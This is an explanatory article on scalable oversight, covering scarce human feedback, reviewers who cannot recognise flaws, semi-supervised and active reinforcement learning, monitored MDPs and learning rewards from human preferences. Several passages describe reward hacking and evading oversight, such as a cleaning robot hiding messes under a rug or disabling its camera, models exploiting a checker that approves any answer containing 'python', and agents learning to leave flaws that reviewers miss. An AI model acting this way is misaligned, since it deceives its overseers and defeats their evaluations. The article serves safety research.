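# Two meanings of scalable oversight: scarce human feedback and systems humans cannot judge

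## What oversight is and two ways it can fall short

In AI safety research, oversight means evaluating what an AI system does, either to train it or to decide whether to accept its work. An engineer does much the same when reading a colleague's code before it goes into a product. Scalable oversight is the problem of how people can keep evaluating AI systems properly when the systems do more work, or harder work, than people can easily check.

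Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for two different problems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) sets out the costly-feedback sense, in which a correct evaluation is available but costs too much to give often. In the superhuman-systems sense, the overseer lacks the knowledge or skill to evaluate the system unaided. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) uses the term in this second sense, for systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. *AI Alignment* (2023), a long survey of the field, covers both problems under one heading, though they call for different remedies.

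### Rewards, labels and proxies

Much of the discussion concerns reinforcement learning, a way of training in which a system (the agent) tries actions, receives a score (the reward) for the results and shifts towards whatever scores well. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation, and an episode is one complete attempt at the task. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat. At first the thermostat switches the heater on and off at random, and the temperature swings wildly. It earns more reward when the room is near 70°F, and over many episodes it settles on a policy of turning the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm.

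Suppose the householder with the thermostat wants everyone in the house to be comfortable, rather than 70°F for its own sake. Everyone's comfort is the true objective, the evaluation the designer would use every time if time and money allowed. Applying it would mean going from room to room every few minutes and asking people whether they are comfortable. The temperature in the hallway is a proxy, a signal that is easier to get but tracks the true objective imperfectly, since the hallway thermometer can read 70°F while the back bedroom is freezing. Each answer someone gives when asked is a label, one output of the oversight process.

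Labels can be scores, pass-or-fail verdicts or choices between two behaviours. For chatbots, they are often choices between two answers to the same prompt. Developers train a second model to predict those choices so that they can use its predictions in place of human choices. Lambert describes the result as a proxy reward for human preferences. OpenAI used 33,000 prompts to train this second model for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

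### Ten thousand actions and 500 hours

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions inside a company's software, such as editing files, changing settings, and handling customers' requests. The company's reviewers have 500 hours. They need 2 hours to review one action fully, and they always reach the right verdict when they do. They can therefore review 250 actions, or 2.5% of the total, and the company has to extrapolate from those to the other 9,750.

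Suppose 500 of the 10,000 actions, or 5%, contain a flaw. Reviewers who check a random 250 would find twelve or thirteen flawed actions on average, but the number varies by chance. Finding eight would give an estimated flaw rate of 3.2%, and finding eighteen would give 7.2%. The standard error, which measures how far such an estimate typically strays by chance, is about 1.4 percentage points here. It shrinks with the square root of the number of reviews, so reviewing four times as many actions would halve it.

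The company also wants to know which of the unreviewed actions are bad, which is harder. If one rare kind of flaw accounts for 20 of the 10,000 actions, a random sample of 250 has about a 60% chance of containing none of them. The reviewers would then have no example of the flaw, and neither would any model that learns from their verdicts. Reviewing 1,000 actions lowers the chance of missing the flaw entirely to about 12%.

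Spending more on reviews fixes this shortage of human feedback, and so does learning more from each label. For instance, reviewers can judge the actions whose verdicts are hardest to predict, or developers can find an easily checked sign that tends to accompany the flaw. Either way, the reviewers do the same work as before, and their verdicts are just as good.

If the flaw is instead something the reviewers cannot recognise, such as a type of security hole none of them has heard of, they spend the full two hours on each action and approve it. In 500 hours they approve 250 actions. In 20,000 hours they approve all 10,000, including the 500 that are flawed. Their estimate of the flaw rate is 0% in both cases, which is five points too low. The extra hours even do some harm, because they make the wrong estimate look more reliable. By a common rule of thumb, 250 clean reviews are still compatible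 with a flaw rate of a little over 1%, whereas 10,000 clean reviews appear to rule flaws out.

Reviewers may also know only some kinds of flaw. The table gives the typical error in the estimated flaw rate, in percentage points, when the true rate is 5%.

| Hours | Actions reviewed | Reviewers recognise every flaw | Reviewers recognise half the flaws, always the same kinds | Reviewers recognise no flaws |
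|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 250 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 5.0 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.7 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 8,000 | 4,000 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 20,000 | 10,000 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 |

### Why more labels cure one error and not the other

The expected squared error of an estimate is the square of its bias plus its variance. Variance is the scatter that comes from labeling only some of the cases, and it falls as the number of labels rises. Bias is how far off the labels are on average, and adding more labels does not reduce it. Scarce but correct labels therefore produce variance, while systematically wrong labels produce bias, which makes up almost all the remaining error once the sample is large.

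Two American surveys of vaccine uptake had this problem in 2021, though each had more than 10,000 respondents. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) compared them with official figures and found that in March the Delphi-Facebook survey overestimated state-level uptake by 16 percentage points and the Census Household Pulse survey by 9. Delphi-Facebook's margins of error were tiny because the usual formulas measure only scatter. The error came from an unrepresentative set of respondents rather than from reviewers who could not recognise a flaw, but in both cases collecting more data of the same kind does not remove it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) similarly argues that influences on human preference labels average out as the dataset grows if they are independent and centred on a stable preference,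 but that a persistent push in one direction remains.

More reviewers can therefore correct some wrong labels but not others. A tired reviewer who knows what the flaw looks like but randomly misses it 40% of the time will undercount the flaws no matter how many actions she reviews. If three such reviewers check each action independently, together they will catch about 94% of the flaws. But if all three lack the same knowledge needed to recognize the flaw, they will all approve it, and paying for the extra reviews won't help.

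In training, the distinction determines what the agent learns. Much current training replaces human judges with an automatic checker, such as a program that compares an answer with the answer key. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of what happens when the checker errs. In its simple model, *a* is the chance that the checker approves a wrong answer and *b* is the chance that it rejects a right one. The checker therefore approves right answers more often than wrong ones by a margin J = 1 − *a* − *b*. A checker that errs 20% of the time in each direction has J = 0.6. Its signal is weaker but still favors right answers, and more training can make up for the weakness. The reviewers who approve everything have *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, so J = 0. They give flawed and sound actions the same verdict, so even a large number of their verdicts contains no information about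 the flaw.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared two kinds of checker error by training small language models on arithmetic problems, where the true answer is always known. Moderate random errors slowed learning, but the models ended up about as good as with a perfect checker. Then the researchers had the checker approve any answer containing the word "python", right or wrong. The models began writing Python-like code and giving an arbitrary number as its output. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. The overall error rate at the start of training did not predict this, because a checker can wrongly approve few answers at first and many once the model has learned what it approves.

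The same experiments show that systematic errors don't always do lasting damage and that random errors sometimes can. A checker that consistently rejected correct answers in one particular format only delayed learning, since the models could switch to another format. Gupta and Joshi point out that random errors can lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed, and one model in their survey collapsed when 30% of its rewards were flipped. The most dangerous labels are wrong approvals that the agent can learn to obtain. The unrecognised security hole may be an example. An agent that leaves the hole in gets the same reward as one that does not, so if leaving it in also makes the job quicker, training may well favour it.

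### Choosing a remedy

If correct labels are merely scarce, the company in the example should buy more reviewer hours or use its existing ones better, but if its reviewers cannot see the flaw, it has to change what they are able to judge. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, says scalable oversight methods aim to reduce hard problems to easier ones that humans can judge reliably. It gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading the code whether it will run. The judges might get help from another AI model or listen to a debate between two models. A more technical post from the institute, *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, treats the human judge as a source of answers that a procedure can consult. The procedure has to sample enough answers to overcome random noise, and it has to use different questions if the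 judge is systematically wrong.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes a similar distinction. It classes mistakes due to limited time, attention or care as tractable, and the inability to judge difficult tasks as fundamental. Its evidence for this inability includes an earlier study in which people with unlimited time to check a model's summaries of passages still missed more than half of the critical errors.

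A company that misdiagnoses the problem wastes money. If its reviewers don't know enough to recognize the flaws, increasing the review budget fortyfold gets it 10,000 approvals and a false sense of security. It can also waste money by setting up AI debates when it only needs to pay for more review time, because any reviewer would spot the flaws in two hours.

A company cannot tell from the labels alone which problem it has, because 250 approvals look the same whether the agent's work is sound or the reviewers cannot see what is wrong with it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes delivered correct code, sometimes code with a silent defect and sometimes code that visibly failed. Participants readily caught the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, and were often highly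 confident when they missed them. Some had run only generic checks, which more time or effort might have fixed. Others had seen evidence of the defect and misread it, so more time spent the same way might not have helped them. The researchers could tell these cases apart only because they had planted the defects themselves. Anyone who wants to know whether reviewers lack time or understanding likewise needs an answer that does not come from the reviewers, and can then check whether extra time moves their verdicts towards it.

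In practice, overseers are often short of both time and understanding, and the shortage of time may come first. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm reviewers long before experts become unable to understand it.

A handful of cases show how the term "scalable oversight" went from describing scarce human feedback to describing systems humans cannot judge. The first are an imaginary office-cleaning robot in 2016 and a simulated backflip learned from human choices in 2017. Proposals to give judges AI assistance followed in 2018, and in 2022 non-experts answered exam questions with a chatbot's help. Later work covers how to divide a budget between cheap labels and good ones, and by 2026 the material to be judged includes machine-checked proofs and code that nobody has read.

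## The office robot of 2016: a true reward seen only rarely

In June 2016, Amodei and five colleagues from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published a list of five practical problems that could lead AI systems to cause accidents. They used "accident" for any case in which a designer had one task in mind but the finished system did something harmful and unexpected. They sorted the problems by where the design goes wrong.

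Negative side effects and reward hacking start with a badly written objective. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room may knock over a vase on the way, and a robot rewarded for seeing no mess may disable its own vision. Unsafe exploration and changed surroundings can cause harm even when the objective is right. A robot trying out mopping strategies may put a wet mop in an electrical outlet, and a robot that learned its habits in an office may bring them to a factory floor. The fifth problem is scalable oversight in the scarce-feedback sense. Here too the objective is right, but the system has to extrapolate from a few evaluations of it and may do so badly.

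The paper calls the problem "scalable supervision" in its abstract and "scalable oversight" in the section on it, with no difference in meaning. The overview uses both terms and at one point groups the problem, "to a lesser extent", with badly written objectives. That grouping makes sense, because a designer who trains a robot on a stand-in that is easier to measure than the true objective has in effect given it the wrong objective.

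The example throughout is an imaginary robot that cleans an office. It should throw away stray candy wrappers but put aside stray phones, since a phone probably belongs to someone. It can check by asking people whether they have lost anything, but it can't ask about every object it picks up. Whoever lost the phone can answer at once, but would get tired of being asked about wrappers, pen caps and receipts too.

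The robot's full objective might be how happy the user would be with its work after inspecting it in detail for a few hours. No user will do that for every training example, so the designer uses proxies, such as whether the user seems happy on seeing the office or whether any dirt is visible on the floor. Amodei and colleagues point out that the gap between the proxy and the true objective makes the other problems worse. A user who inspected the office thoroughly would find the broken vase or the disabled camera, but one who glanced at the floor might not. Using the user's judgment after a detailed inspection as the true objective assumes that this judgment is correct, which is reasonable for a clean office.

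### Learning from the evenings nobody inspects

The main framework in the 2016 paper is semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes or steps, but its performance counts on all of them. Suppose the robot cleans the office on 1,000 evenings, and the office manager has 60 hours for inspections that take three hours each. She can inspect the robot's work on only 20 evenings, though the other 980 matter just as much to the people who work there.

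The 20 inspections can fall on random evenings, or the robot can request them when it expects to learn the most from them. Amodei and colleagues find the second arrangement, called active learning, more interesting. An agent that chooses its own labels has to limit both its requests and its total training time, since it could make fewer requests by practising for years or finish sooner by asking every night.

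The simplest way to train the robot is to throw away the 980 uninspected evenings and run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on the remaining 20. This baseline learns very slowly. The aim is to learn almost as quickly and robustly as if the manager had inspected every evening, which is possible only if the uninspected evenings contain useful information. They contain a lot, because only the manager's verdict is missing and the robot still saw the rooms, moved things, and found out what happened next.

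Amodei and colleagues list four ways to use this material:

- In supervised reward learning, the developers train a reward model on the inspected evenings and use it to estimate the reward for the rest. Estimated rewards should count for less than observed ones, because they may be wrong.
- In semi-supervised or active reward learning, the reward model also learns from the unlabelled evenings, or the agent picks out notable events, such as finding a phone, and asks for the reward attached to them.
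- Unsupervised value iteration improves the agent's estimates of how good each situation is in the long run.
- Unsupervised model learning improves the agent's model of how the world responds to its actions, for agents that plan with such a model.

Value iteration, like many reinforcement learning algorithms, stores a value *V*(*s*) for each situation *s*, meaning the total reward the agent can expect from there on. After moving from *s* to a new situation *s*′ and receiving reward *r*, the agent performs a Bellman update, which shifts *V*(*s*) towards *r* + γ*V*(*s*′), where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. On an uninspected evening the robot doesn't observe *r*, but it does observe that *s* led to *s*′. If it has learned from an inspection that an overflowing bin is bad, and it observes on many uninspected evenings that a nearly full bin overflows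 by morning, it can infer that leaving a bin nearly full is bad too, without anyone inspecting a nearly full bin.

An important part of the task is finding proxies and learning when to trust them. The robot might start from detailed human evaluations and discover that the answer to "is the room clean?" predicts them well, and then that checking for visible dirt predicts that answer. Each proxy takes less effort to check than the measure before it but is less accurate. The robot could learn a good cleaning policy this way from very few detailed evaluations.

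The rare inspections also determine whether the robot gains anything by cheating. Suppose it sweeps a mess under the rug, and the manager glances round, sees no dirt and looks pleased. If the robot trained on her reaction alone, it would learn to use the rug every time. But its true reward is the verdict she would reach after a three-hour inspection, during which she would lift the rug, so hiding the mess earns no true reward. It also breaks the link between her reaction and the true reward, and the robot needs that link to learn from her reaction on evenings without an inspection. Amodei and colleagues suggest that reliable but infrequent evaluation may therefore encourage an agent to be open about what it has done.

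Random inspections can miss the trick, just as they can miss the company's rare flaw. If the robot has hidden messes under the rug on 30 of the 1,000 evenings, there is about a 54% chance that none of those evenings is among the 20 the manager inspects. Active learning could help, since a robot that is unsure how she would judge a hidden mess can ask her to inspect that evening. Inspections also reveal the trick only if she lifts the rug. If the robot could hide messes in places she would never think to look, the problem would be one of overseeing superhuman systems.

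### Hints and hierarchies

Semi-supervised reinforcement learning still relies on full evaluations of individual episodes. Distant supervision replaces some of them with rough information about the system's decisions as a whole, or with noisy hints about the right answer. In work on language, for example, a user might tell a system that sentences contain at least one noun on average, and the system can then reject ways of labelling words that leave most sentences without any. In another program, DeepDive, users write rules that each produce many unreliable labels. An office manager could tell the robot that hardly any of the electronic devices it finds are rubbish, without inspecting any of them.

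Statistical methods for text are hard to apply to agents because they usually assume that the examples are independent draws from one fixed source. A robot's actions change what it encounters next, so the proportion of rubbish on the desks today depends on what it threw out yesterday.

Hierarchical reinforcement learning reduces the number of human evaluations by delegating. A top-level agent makes a small number of broad decisions, such as "clear the desks" or "mop the kitchen", and receives reward over correspondingly long periods. It hands each task to a sub-agent and rewards the sub-agent for completing it. Sub-agents can delegate in turn, and the agents at the lowest level move the robot's wheels and grippers.

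Suppose the manager gives one verdict every Friday. During the week, the top-level agent hands out 25 tasks, and the sub-agents make 50,000 movements to carry them out. After a bad verdict, a single agent would have to work out which of the 50,000 movements were to blame, while the top-level agent only has to consider its 25 decisions. The agent above the sub-agents scores each task as soon as they finish it, so they get frequent rewards even though the manager gives very few. Amodei and colleagues call the approach particularly promising for this reason.

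"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" notes in a footnote that sub-agents may do things that don't serve the top-level agent's real goals, just as the top-level agent may do things that don't serve the human's. A sub-agent rewarded for bare desks might throw everything away, including phones. That reward is itself a proxy, set by the top-level agent rather than by a person. Hierarchy reduces the need for human labels by having a machine do some of the evaluation, so the manager depends on the top-level agent to notice the missing phones or to trace Friday's complaints back to the right task. The 2018 proposals for amplification also split a large task among AI helpers, but to improve the human's verdict.

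Amodei and colleagues proposed experiments for semi-supervised reinforcement learning but not for hierarchical reinforcement learning, and none of the experiments described below on rewards that are hard to obtain uses a hierarchy. A test of whether the hierarchical method works as oversight would have to measure more than learning speed. It would compare how many top-level verdicts a system of sub-agents and a single agent each need to reach a given standard, and check how often the sub-agents earn their own rewards in ways the human would reject.

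### Paul Christiano's price for a label

Much of the discussion of semi-supervised reinforcement learning comes from an informal essay of that title by Paul Christiano, one of the paper's six authors, as they acknowledge in a footnote. His companion essay *Efficient feedback*, published on Arbital, a website that collected writing on AI alignment, explains why human feedback is so expensive.

In image classification, people label a set of pictures once, and researchers can use it to train any number of models. Christiano contrasts this with a system that answers questions. Developers could train the system to imitate human answers, but it would then get no credit for a good answer that differs from the human one. It would also not learn to admit ignorance where a human would know the answer, or to outperform people on questions it finds easy. Having people score the system's own answers avoids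 these drawbacks. But the scores apply only to the answers that system gives, so people have to score new answers as it improves during training.

Christiano's remedies anticipate much of the 2016 text. Developers can train an evaluator alongside the system to predict human ratings, focus human feedback on the most informative cases, and combine that feedback with unlabelled data. He also considers whether people should score answers or compare several of them. With comparisons, the standard rises as the system improves, whereas a scoring scale would need constant adjustment.

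The essay also contains an early use of "scalable". Christiano prefers "scalable" approaches, meaning ones that depend little on the details of the learning algorithm and become more efficient as algorithms improve. His usage therefore already concerns better AI, not just more of it. He also thought the cost of human feedback was a serious obstacle to studying AI control at the time, regardless of any future system.

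In the essay on semi-supervised reinforcement learning, Christiano gave this cost a number. He proposed judging an algorithm by

*N* + 1000*F*,

where *N* is the number of training episodes and *F* is the number on which the agent receives feedback. One label costs as much as a thousand episodes, and a lower total is better. An agent that needs 20,000 episodes with labels on 200 of them costs 20,000 + 200,000 = 220,000. An agent that learns the same task in 5,000 episodes, all of them labelled, costs 5,000 + 5,000,000 = 5,005,000, which is nearly 23 times as much even though it practised only a quarter as long. The agent with 200 labels could practise for 4.8 million episodes before it became the more expensive of the two.

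The baseline also achieves little by this measure. Suppose an ordinary algorithm needs 5,000 labelled episodes, and the human labels a random 10%. If the algorithm ignores the unlabelled episodes, it has to run 50,000 episodes to collect its 5,000 labels. This costs 5,050,000, slightly more than labelling every episode from the start. Labelling less often saves money only if the agent learns from the unlabelled episodes. If it learned enough from them to finish in 10,000 episodes with 1,000 labels, the cost would fall to 1,010,000, about a fifth of the cost of labelling every episode.

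*F* counts labels but does not measure whether they are correct. That suits a problem in which the laborious evaluation is assumed to be correct. Christiano also wanted to allow for a laborious evaluation because, if it only has to happen rarely, it can include bootstrapping, in which a person judges the agent's behaviour with the help of AI systems. Such an evaluation would take far more work than a glance from the user, but it might be correct where the user alone would be wrong.

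This connects the two senses of scalable oversight from the start. Later proposals for assisted judging are meant to produce verdicts that people can trust on work they could not evaluate alone. These verdicts tend to take more work to reach, as a debate between two models takes longer to follow than a single answer. Semi-supervised reinforcement learning is a way to train on verdicts that take too much work to give often. A developer might need both, since better semi-supervised learning does not make the verdicts more accurate.

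### Hiding the reward on purpose

Amodei and colleagues proposed starting with very simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. The agent would see its reward on only a random 10% of episodes, and the experiment would test whether it learns nearly as quickly as an agent that always sees its reward. They expected this to work because the reward in such tasks has a simple structure.

The next experiments would use Atari games, where an agent could learn to play from a few direct reward signals if it worked out that the score on the screen represents the reward. Without a visible score, it might learn by asking a few well-chosen questions, such as how many points it got on the frame where an enemy ship blew up. Researchers could also let the agent alter the displayed score without changing the real one, to test whether it still pursues the true reward when the proxy is easy to fake.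 The last step would be a task with a much more complex reward, such as robot locomotion. If the agent needed few enough rewards, a person could supply them directly.

*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), a 2016 workshop paper put online four years later, studied the active version in its simplest form. At every step, the agent decides whether to see its reward, and each look subtracts a fixed amount *c* from its total. Rewards it doesn't see still count towards that total. The setup was meant for cases such as clinical trials, where the reward is how well a patient does and finding out requires expensive medical tests.

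They began with the multi-armed bandit, in which an agent chooses over and over among options with unknown average payoffs. Its regret is what it loses compared with always picking the best option, and here that includes the price of looking. Over *n* rounds,

regret = expected sum of (μ* − *R*ₜ + *cQ*ₜ),

where μ* is the average payoff of the best option, *R*ₜ is the payoff in round *t*, and *Q*ₜ is 1 if the agent looked and 0 if it did not.

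In an ordinary bandit problem, the worst-case regret over *n* rounds grows like *n*^(1/2). If the agent takes a penalty *c* each time it observes a reward, the worst-case regret grows like *n*^(2/3). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000. The extra regret comes from options that are almost equally good. In the ordinary problem, the agent loses little by trying both while it finds out which is better, because their rewards are almost the same. With the penalty, it loses *c* on every observation it uses to tell them apart, however small the difference.

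The best strategy is to observe the reward for a while and then stop for good, because information is less useful when fewer rounds remain. A single extra observation rarely changes which option seems best, so an agent that considers only the next observation will conclude that it is worthless and stop too early. Krueger and colleagues had their agent estimate how many observations in a row it would take to change its mind, then compare the total penalty for making them with the expected loss from committing now. This rule never quite beat the best alternative, but it performed more reliably across different penalties.

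Krueger and colleagues then moved to tasks where actions lead from one situation to another. In one, the agent travels down a long corridor that forks at the end. It passes through the corridor whatever it does, so knowing the rewards there can't help it decide what to do, and it should pay to see only the two at the end. Agents that estimated the value of each piece of information did better here because they didn't pay to see the corridor's rewards. They did worse in a plain chain with a reward at the far end, where an agent that never looked did remarkably well when the price was high. The researchers warned against treating any of these results as a rigorous evaluation. Their agents also saw each reward as soon as they paid for it, and a busy human probably couldn't always respond that fast.

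*Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) studies the same problem using an agent that searches ahead through what it might learn before deciding whether a reward is worth observing. In one test environment, the agent chooses between paths at the start, so every later reward affects which path it should take, and it should observe them all. The number of labels an agent needs depends on how many rewards affect a choice, so the same number can be far too many for one task and too few for another.

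Finn, Yu and colleagues published the first practical algorithm for semi-supervised reinforcement learning with neural networks in December 2016, in *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*. They credit the idea to Christiano and to Amodei and colleagues, but they made the reward available in some settings and not in others, instead of hiding it on random episodes. For example, a self-driving car might get detailed feedback on a closed course and none on city streets, where it still has to drive well.

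The method, S3G, first trains a policy in the settings with rewards and records its behaviour. The agent then practises in the settings without rewards. S3G repeatedly fits a reward function that scores the recorded behaviour above the agent's current attempts, then trains the agent to score higher on it. Other researchers had used this procedure, called inverse reinforcement learning, to infer goals from human demonstrations, whereas S3G uses the agent's own earlier successes as the demonstrations.

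The researchers tested S3G on four simulated tasks. The settings without rewards had a taller obstacle, a robot arm up to a hundred times heavier, a wider range of targets for the arm to find from a camera image, and a higher wall for a cheetah-like robot to jump. The table gives success rates across a wide range of settings.

| Task | Samples with reward | Extra samples without reward (S3G only) | Standard training | S3G | Training with the true reward everywhere |
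|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 250 | 300 | 65% | 79% | 36% |
| Robot arm | 200 | 900 | 75% | 98% | 80% |
| Robot arm with camera | 250 | 1,300 | 69% | 92% | 100% |
| Cheetah | 600 | 1,400 | 56% | 79% | 86% |

If each sample counts as one episode, Christiano's measure is 200,200 for standard training of the robot arm and 201,100 for S3G. That is an increase of less than half a percent, while the success rate rose from 75% to 98%. The 2016 text expressed hope for this kind of gain from unlabelled experience.

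On the obstacle task, S3G surprisingly did more than twice as well as an agent that saw the true reward everywhere. Finn and colleagues explain that a learned reward can guide an agent towards the goal more smoothly than the true one, which matters when the agent has few samples to learn from. That is plausible, but it means the comparison measures how easy a reward is to learn from as well as how much information it contains. The first of the four methods in the 2016 text, training a model to predict the reward labels, gave mixed results. It beat standard training on the cheetah, with 73%, but reached only 29% on the obstacle and 60% on the arm. A reward model fitted to the easy settings could be wrong in the harder ones.

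Later work applied the idea to agents that learn only from records of past behaviour. *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (2020) aimed to minimise the human reward annotations such agents need, using either labels on individual moments or demonstrations.

### When the owner is out

An agent may also have no way to see its reward, because nobody is there to give it. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) describes a household robot that gets feedback from its owner and from sensors around the home. If it spills water while the owner is out, it receives no penalty, even though the spill is just as bad. The robot should not conclude that any behavior is acceptable when nobody is watching, or that breaking a sensor is a good way to avoid penalties.

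A Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task, specifies the possible situations, the actions available in each, the chances of moving from one situation to another, and the rewards. Parisi and colleagues add a second process, the monitor, which determines whether the agent sees its reward. At each step the environment produces a reward *r*ᵉ, and the agent sees either a number or a blank, written ⊥. The monitor has its own reward *r*ᵐ, which can be negative to penalise monitoring. The agent must maximise the total of *r*ᵉ + *r*ᵐ over time, including every *r*ᵉ it never saw.

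An unobserved reward is different from a reward of zero. In many difficult games the agent receives zero for thousands of steps before it scores, but it observes those zeros. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes an agent in a row of cells with a button that turns on monitoring but incurs a penalty. The best policy is to walk to the rightmost cell with monitoring off and collect a reward the agent can't observe. But the agent can only discover that the reward is there by first pressing the button, which is a bad move in itself, so an agent that tries only what looks rewarding would never press it.

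Some rewards may stay hidden for good, for instance if the human supervisor never works evenings. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an agent in this position look for every reward it has a chance of seeing and, after enough failed attempts, assume the worst about the rest. In the paper's example, one path leads to gold bars, another to a snake, and a third to something the agent can never observe, which may be a second snake or a treasure worth more than the gold. The cautious agent takes the gold and gives up any chance of the treasure, since it could never learn from experience what the third path leads to.

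In one test, the agent saw its rewards only 5% of the time even with the monitor on, and not at all in certain places. It still learned the best cautious policy, though more slowly. The mathematical guarantee bounds the number of steps at which the agent may fall short. This bound is inversely proportional to the chance of seeing a reward, so it is 20 times larger at a 5% chance than at 100%. An agent that knew in advance how the monitor worked needed 30% fewer steps on average. Across 48 benchmark tasks, the algorithm beat the previous best method on 43 and matched it on the other five.

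Kazemipour and colleagues assume a truthful monitor, which shows either the real reward or nothing. This assumption formalizes the scarce-feedback sense of scalable oversight. Their model doesn't cover a judge who confidently approves a security hole, because that judge would report a wrong reward.

These tasks were small enough for the agent to keep a separate record of every situation. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, used neural networks for tasks where that is impossible. Their robot waters eight plants in a room and earns a point for each dry plant it waters. In the first experiment, it could choose to see its reward, but lost 0.2 points for each step it did so. An agent that treated unseen rewards as zero never stopped monitoring, because watering a plant appeared to earn 0.8 points with monitoring and nothing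 without it. An agent with a reward model learned the value of watering, then stopped monitoring and scored close to the best possible.

In the second experiment, the robot saw its rewards only in the left half of the room, but it still watered the plants in the right half about as well. Under the older theory the task was unsolvable, because nothing the agent observes rules out that plants on the right should stay dry. The network treated plants in both halves alike. Then the researchers put cacti in the right half, where watering one loses a point. The robot had never seen a reward for a cactus, and it watered the cacti about as often as the plants, even though the two looked different in its input.

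Every label in that experiment was correct. The error came from an unrepresentative sample, as it did in the vaccine surveys, so more labels from the left half of the room would not have saved the cacti. Unlike in the superhuman-systems sense of scalable oversight, the owner could fix the problem by walking to the other side of the room once.

An agent can also partly protect itself by detecting when its reward estimates are guesses. Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models on the same data from different random starting points. The models predict similar rewards for familiar plants but tend to differ on unfamiliar ones. A cautious agent repeatedly draws ten of the models and improves its policy according to the five most pessimistic, or the single most pessimistic. In a room with several unfamiliar plants, the ordinary agent watered one unfamiliar kind about four times per episode,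 though the figure varied widely between runs. This was more often than it watered the ordinary plants in each zone where it could see its rewards. The cautious agents cut this by about 80% and kept watering the ordinary plants. The drawback is the same as with the hidden treasure, since an unfamiliar plant that did need water would mostly go without.

In the tests by Krueger, Finn, Kazemipour, Mohammedalamen and their colleagues, a program computed the true reward and the researchers hid it from the agent. This let them measure exactly how much the agent lost by not seeing it, but the tests didn't involve the people whose time was supposed to be the scarce resource. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used feedback from people, and its agents needed feedback on less than 1% of what they did.

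## The backflip of 2017: learning a goal from 900 human choices

In June 2017, a year after the list of five problems came out, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who had both helped write it, published an experiment with colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. The scarce feedback in this experiment came from real people. In its best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat the move after a person had made about 900 choices between pairs of short video clips.

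Reinforcement learning agents needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could sit through and score, so Christiano and colleagues wanted to cut the feedback by several orders of magnitude. They were still addressing the problem of scarce human feedback, but they never use the term "scalable oversight". The closest they come is saying that their method reduces "the cost of human oversight", and they cite the 2016 list only for the dangers of a wrong objective.

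They also wanted the method to work for tasks that people can recognise but not demonstrate. For example, almost anyone can tell whether a one-legged robot has done a backflip, even though nobody can show it how. The person can therefore be less capable than the system at the task, as long as they can recognise success.

### Two clips and a choice

Three processes run side by side, and none has to wait for the others:

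- The agent acts in its environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to earn as much predicted reward as possible.
- A program picks pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and sends them to a person. The person picks the better clip, declares a tie or answers "can't tell".
- A reward model trains on the choices collected so far and supplies the predicted rewards.

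Because the reward model scores every step, the agent can practise continuously while the person answers at their own pace. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the backflip took less than an hour of an evaluator's time, while the agent built up about 70 hours of simulated experience. The 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips add up to 45 minutes of footage, roughly 1% of that experience.

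The reward model gives each step of a clip a number. Let *R*₁ and *R*₂ be the totals for the two clips. The model's predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip is

P = exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 to turn pairwise choices into scores. Chess ratings similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to estimate the chance that one beats the other. If the totals are 2.0 and 1.0, the formula gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.731. Totals of 102 and 101 would give the same answer, because only the difference matters.

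Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, which for a single choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the clip the person picked. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person picks the first clip and 1.31 if they pick the second, so a surprising choice changes the model more. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the researchers discard pairs marked "can't tell". The person never explains which moment made a clip better, so training has to infer this from many comparisons, by finding step-by-step rewards whose totals fit the choices.

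People also sometimes press the wrong key, even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which changes the prediction in the example to 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.708. The correction matters more when the totals are far apart. If they differ by 10, the uncorrected formula gives the clip with the lower total about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being chosen, so a single wrong key press produces a loss of 10. With the correction, neither clip's probability can fall below 5%, so the loss can't exceed 3.

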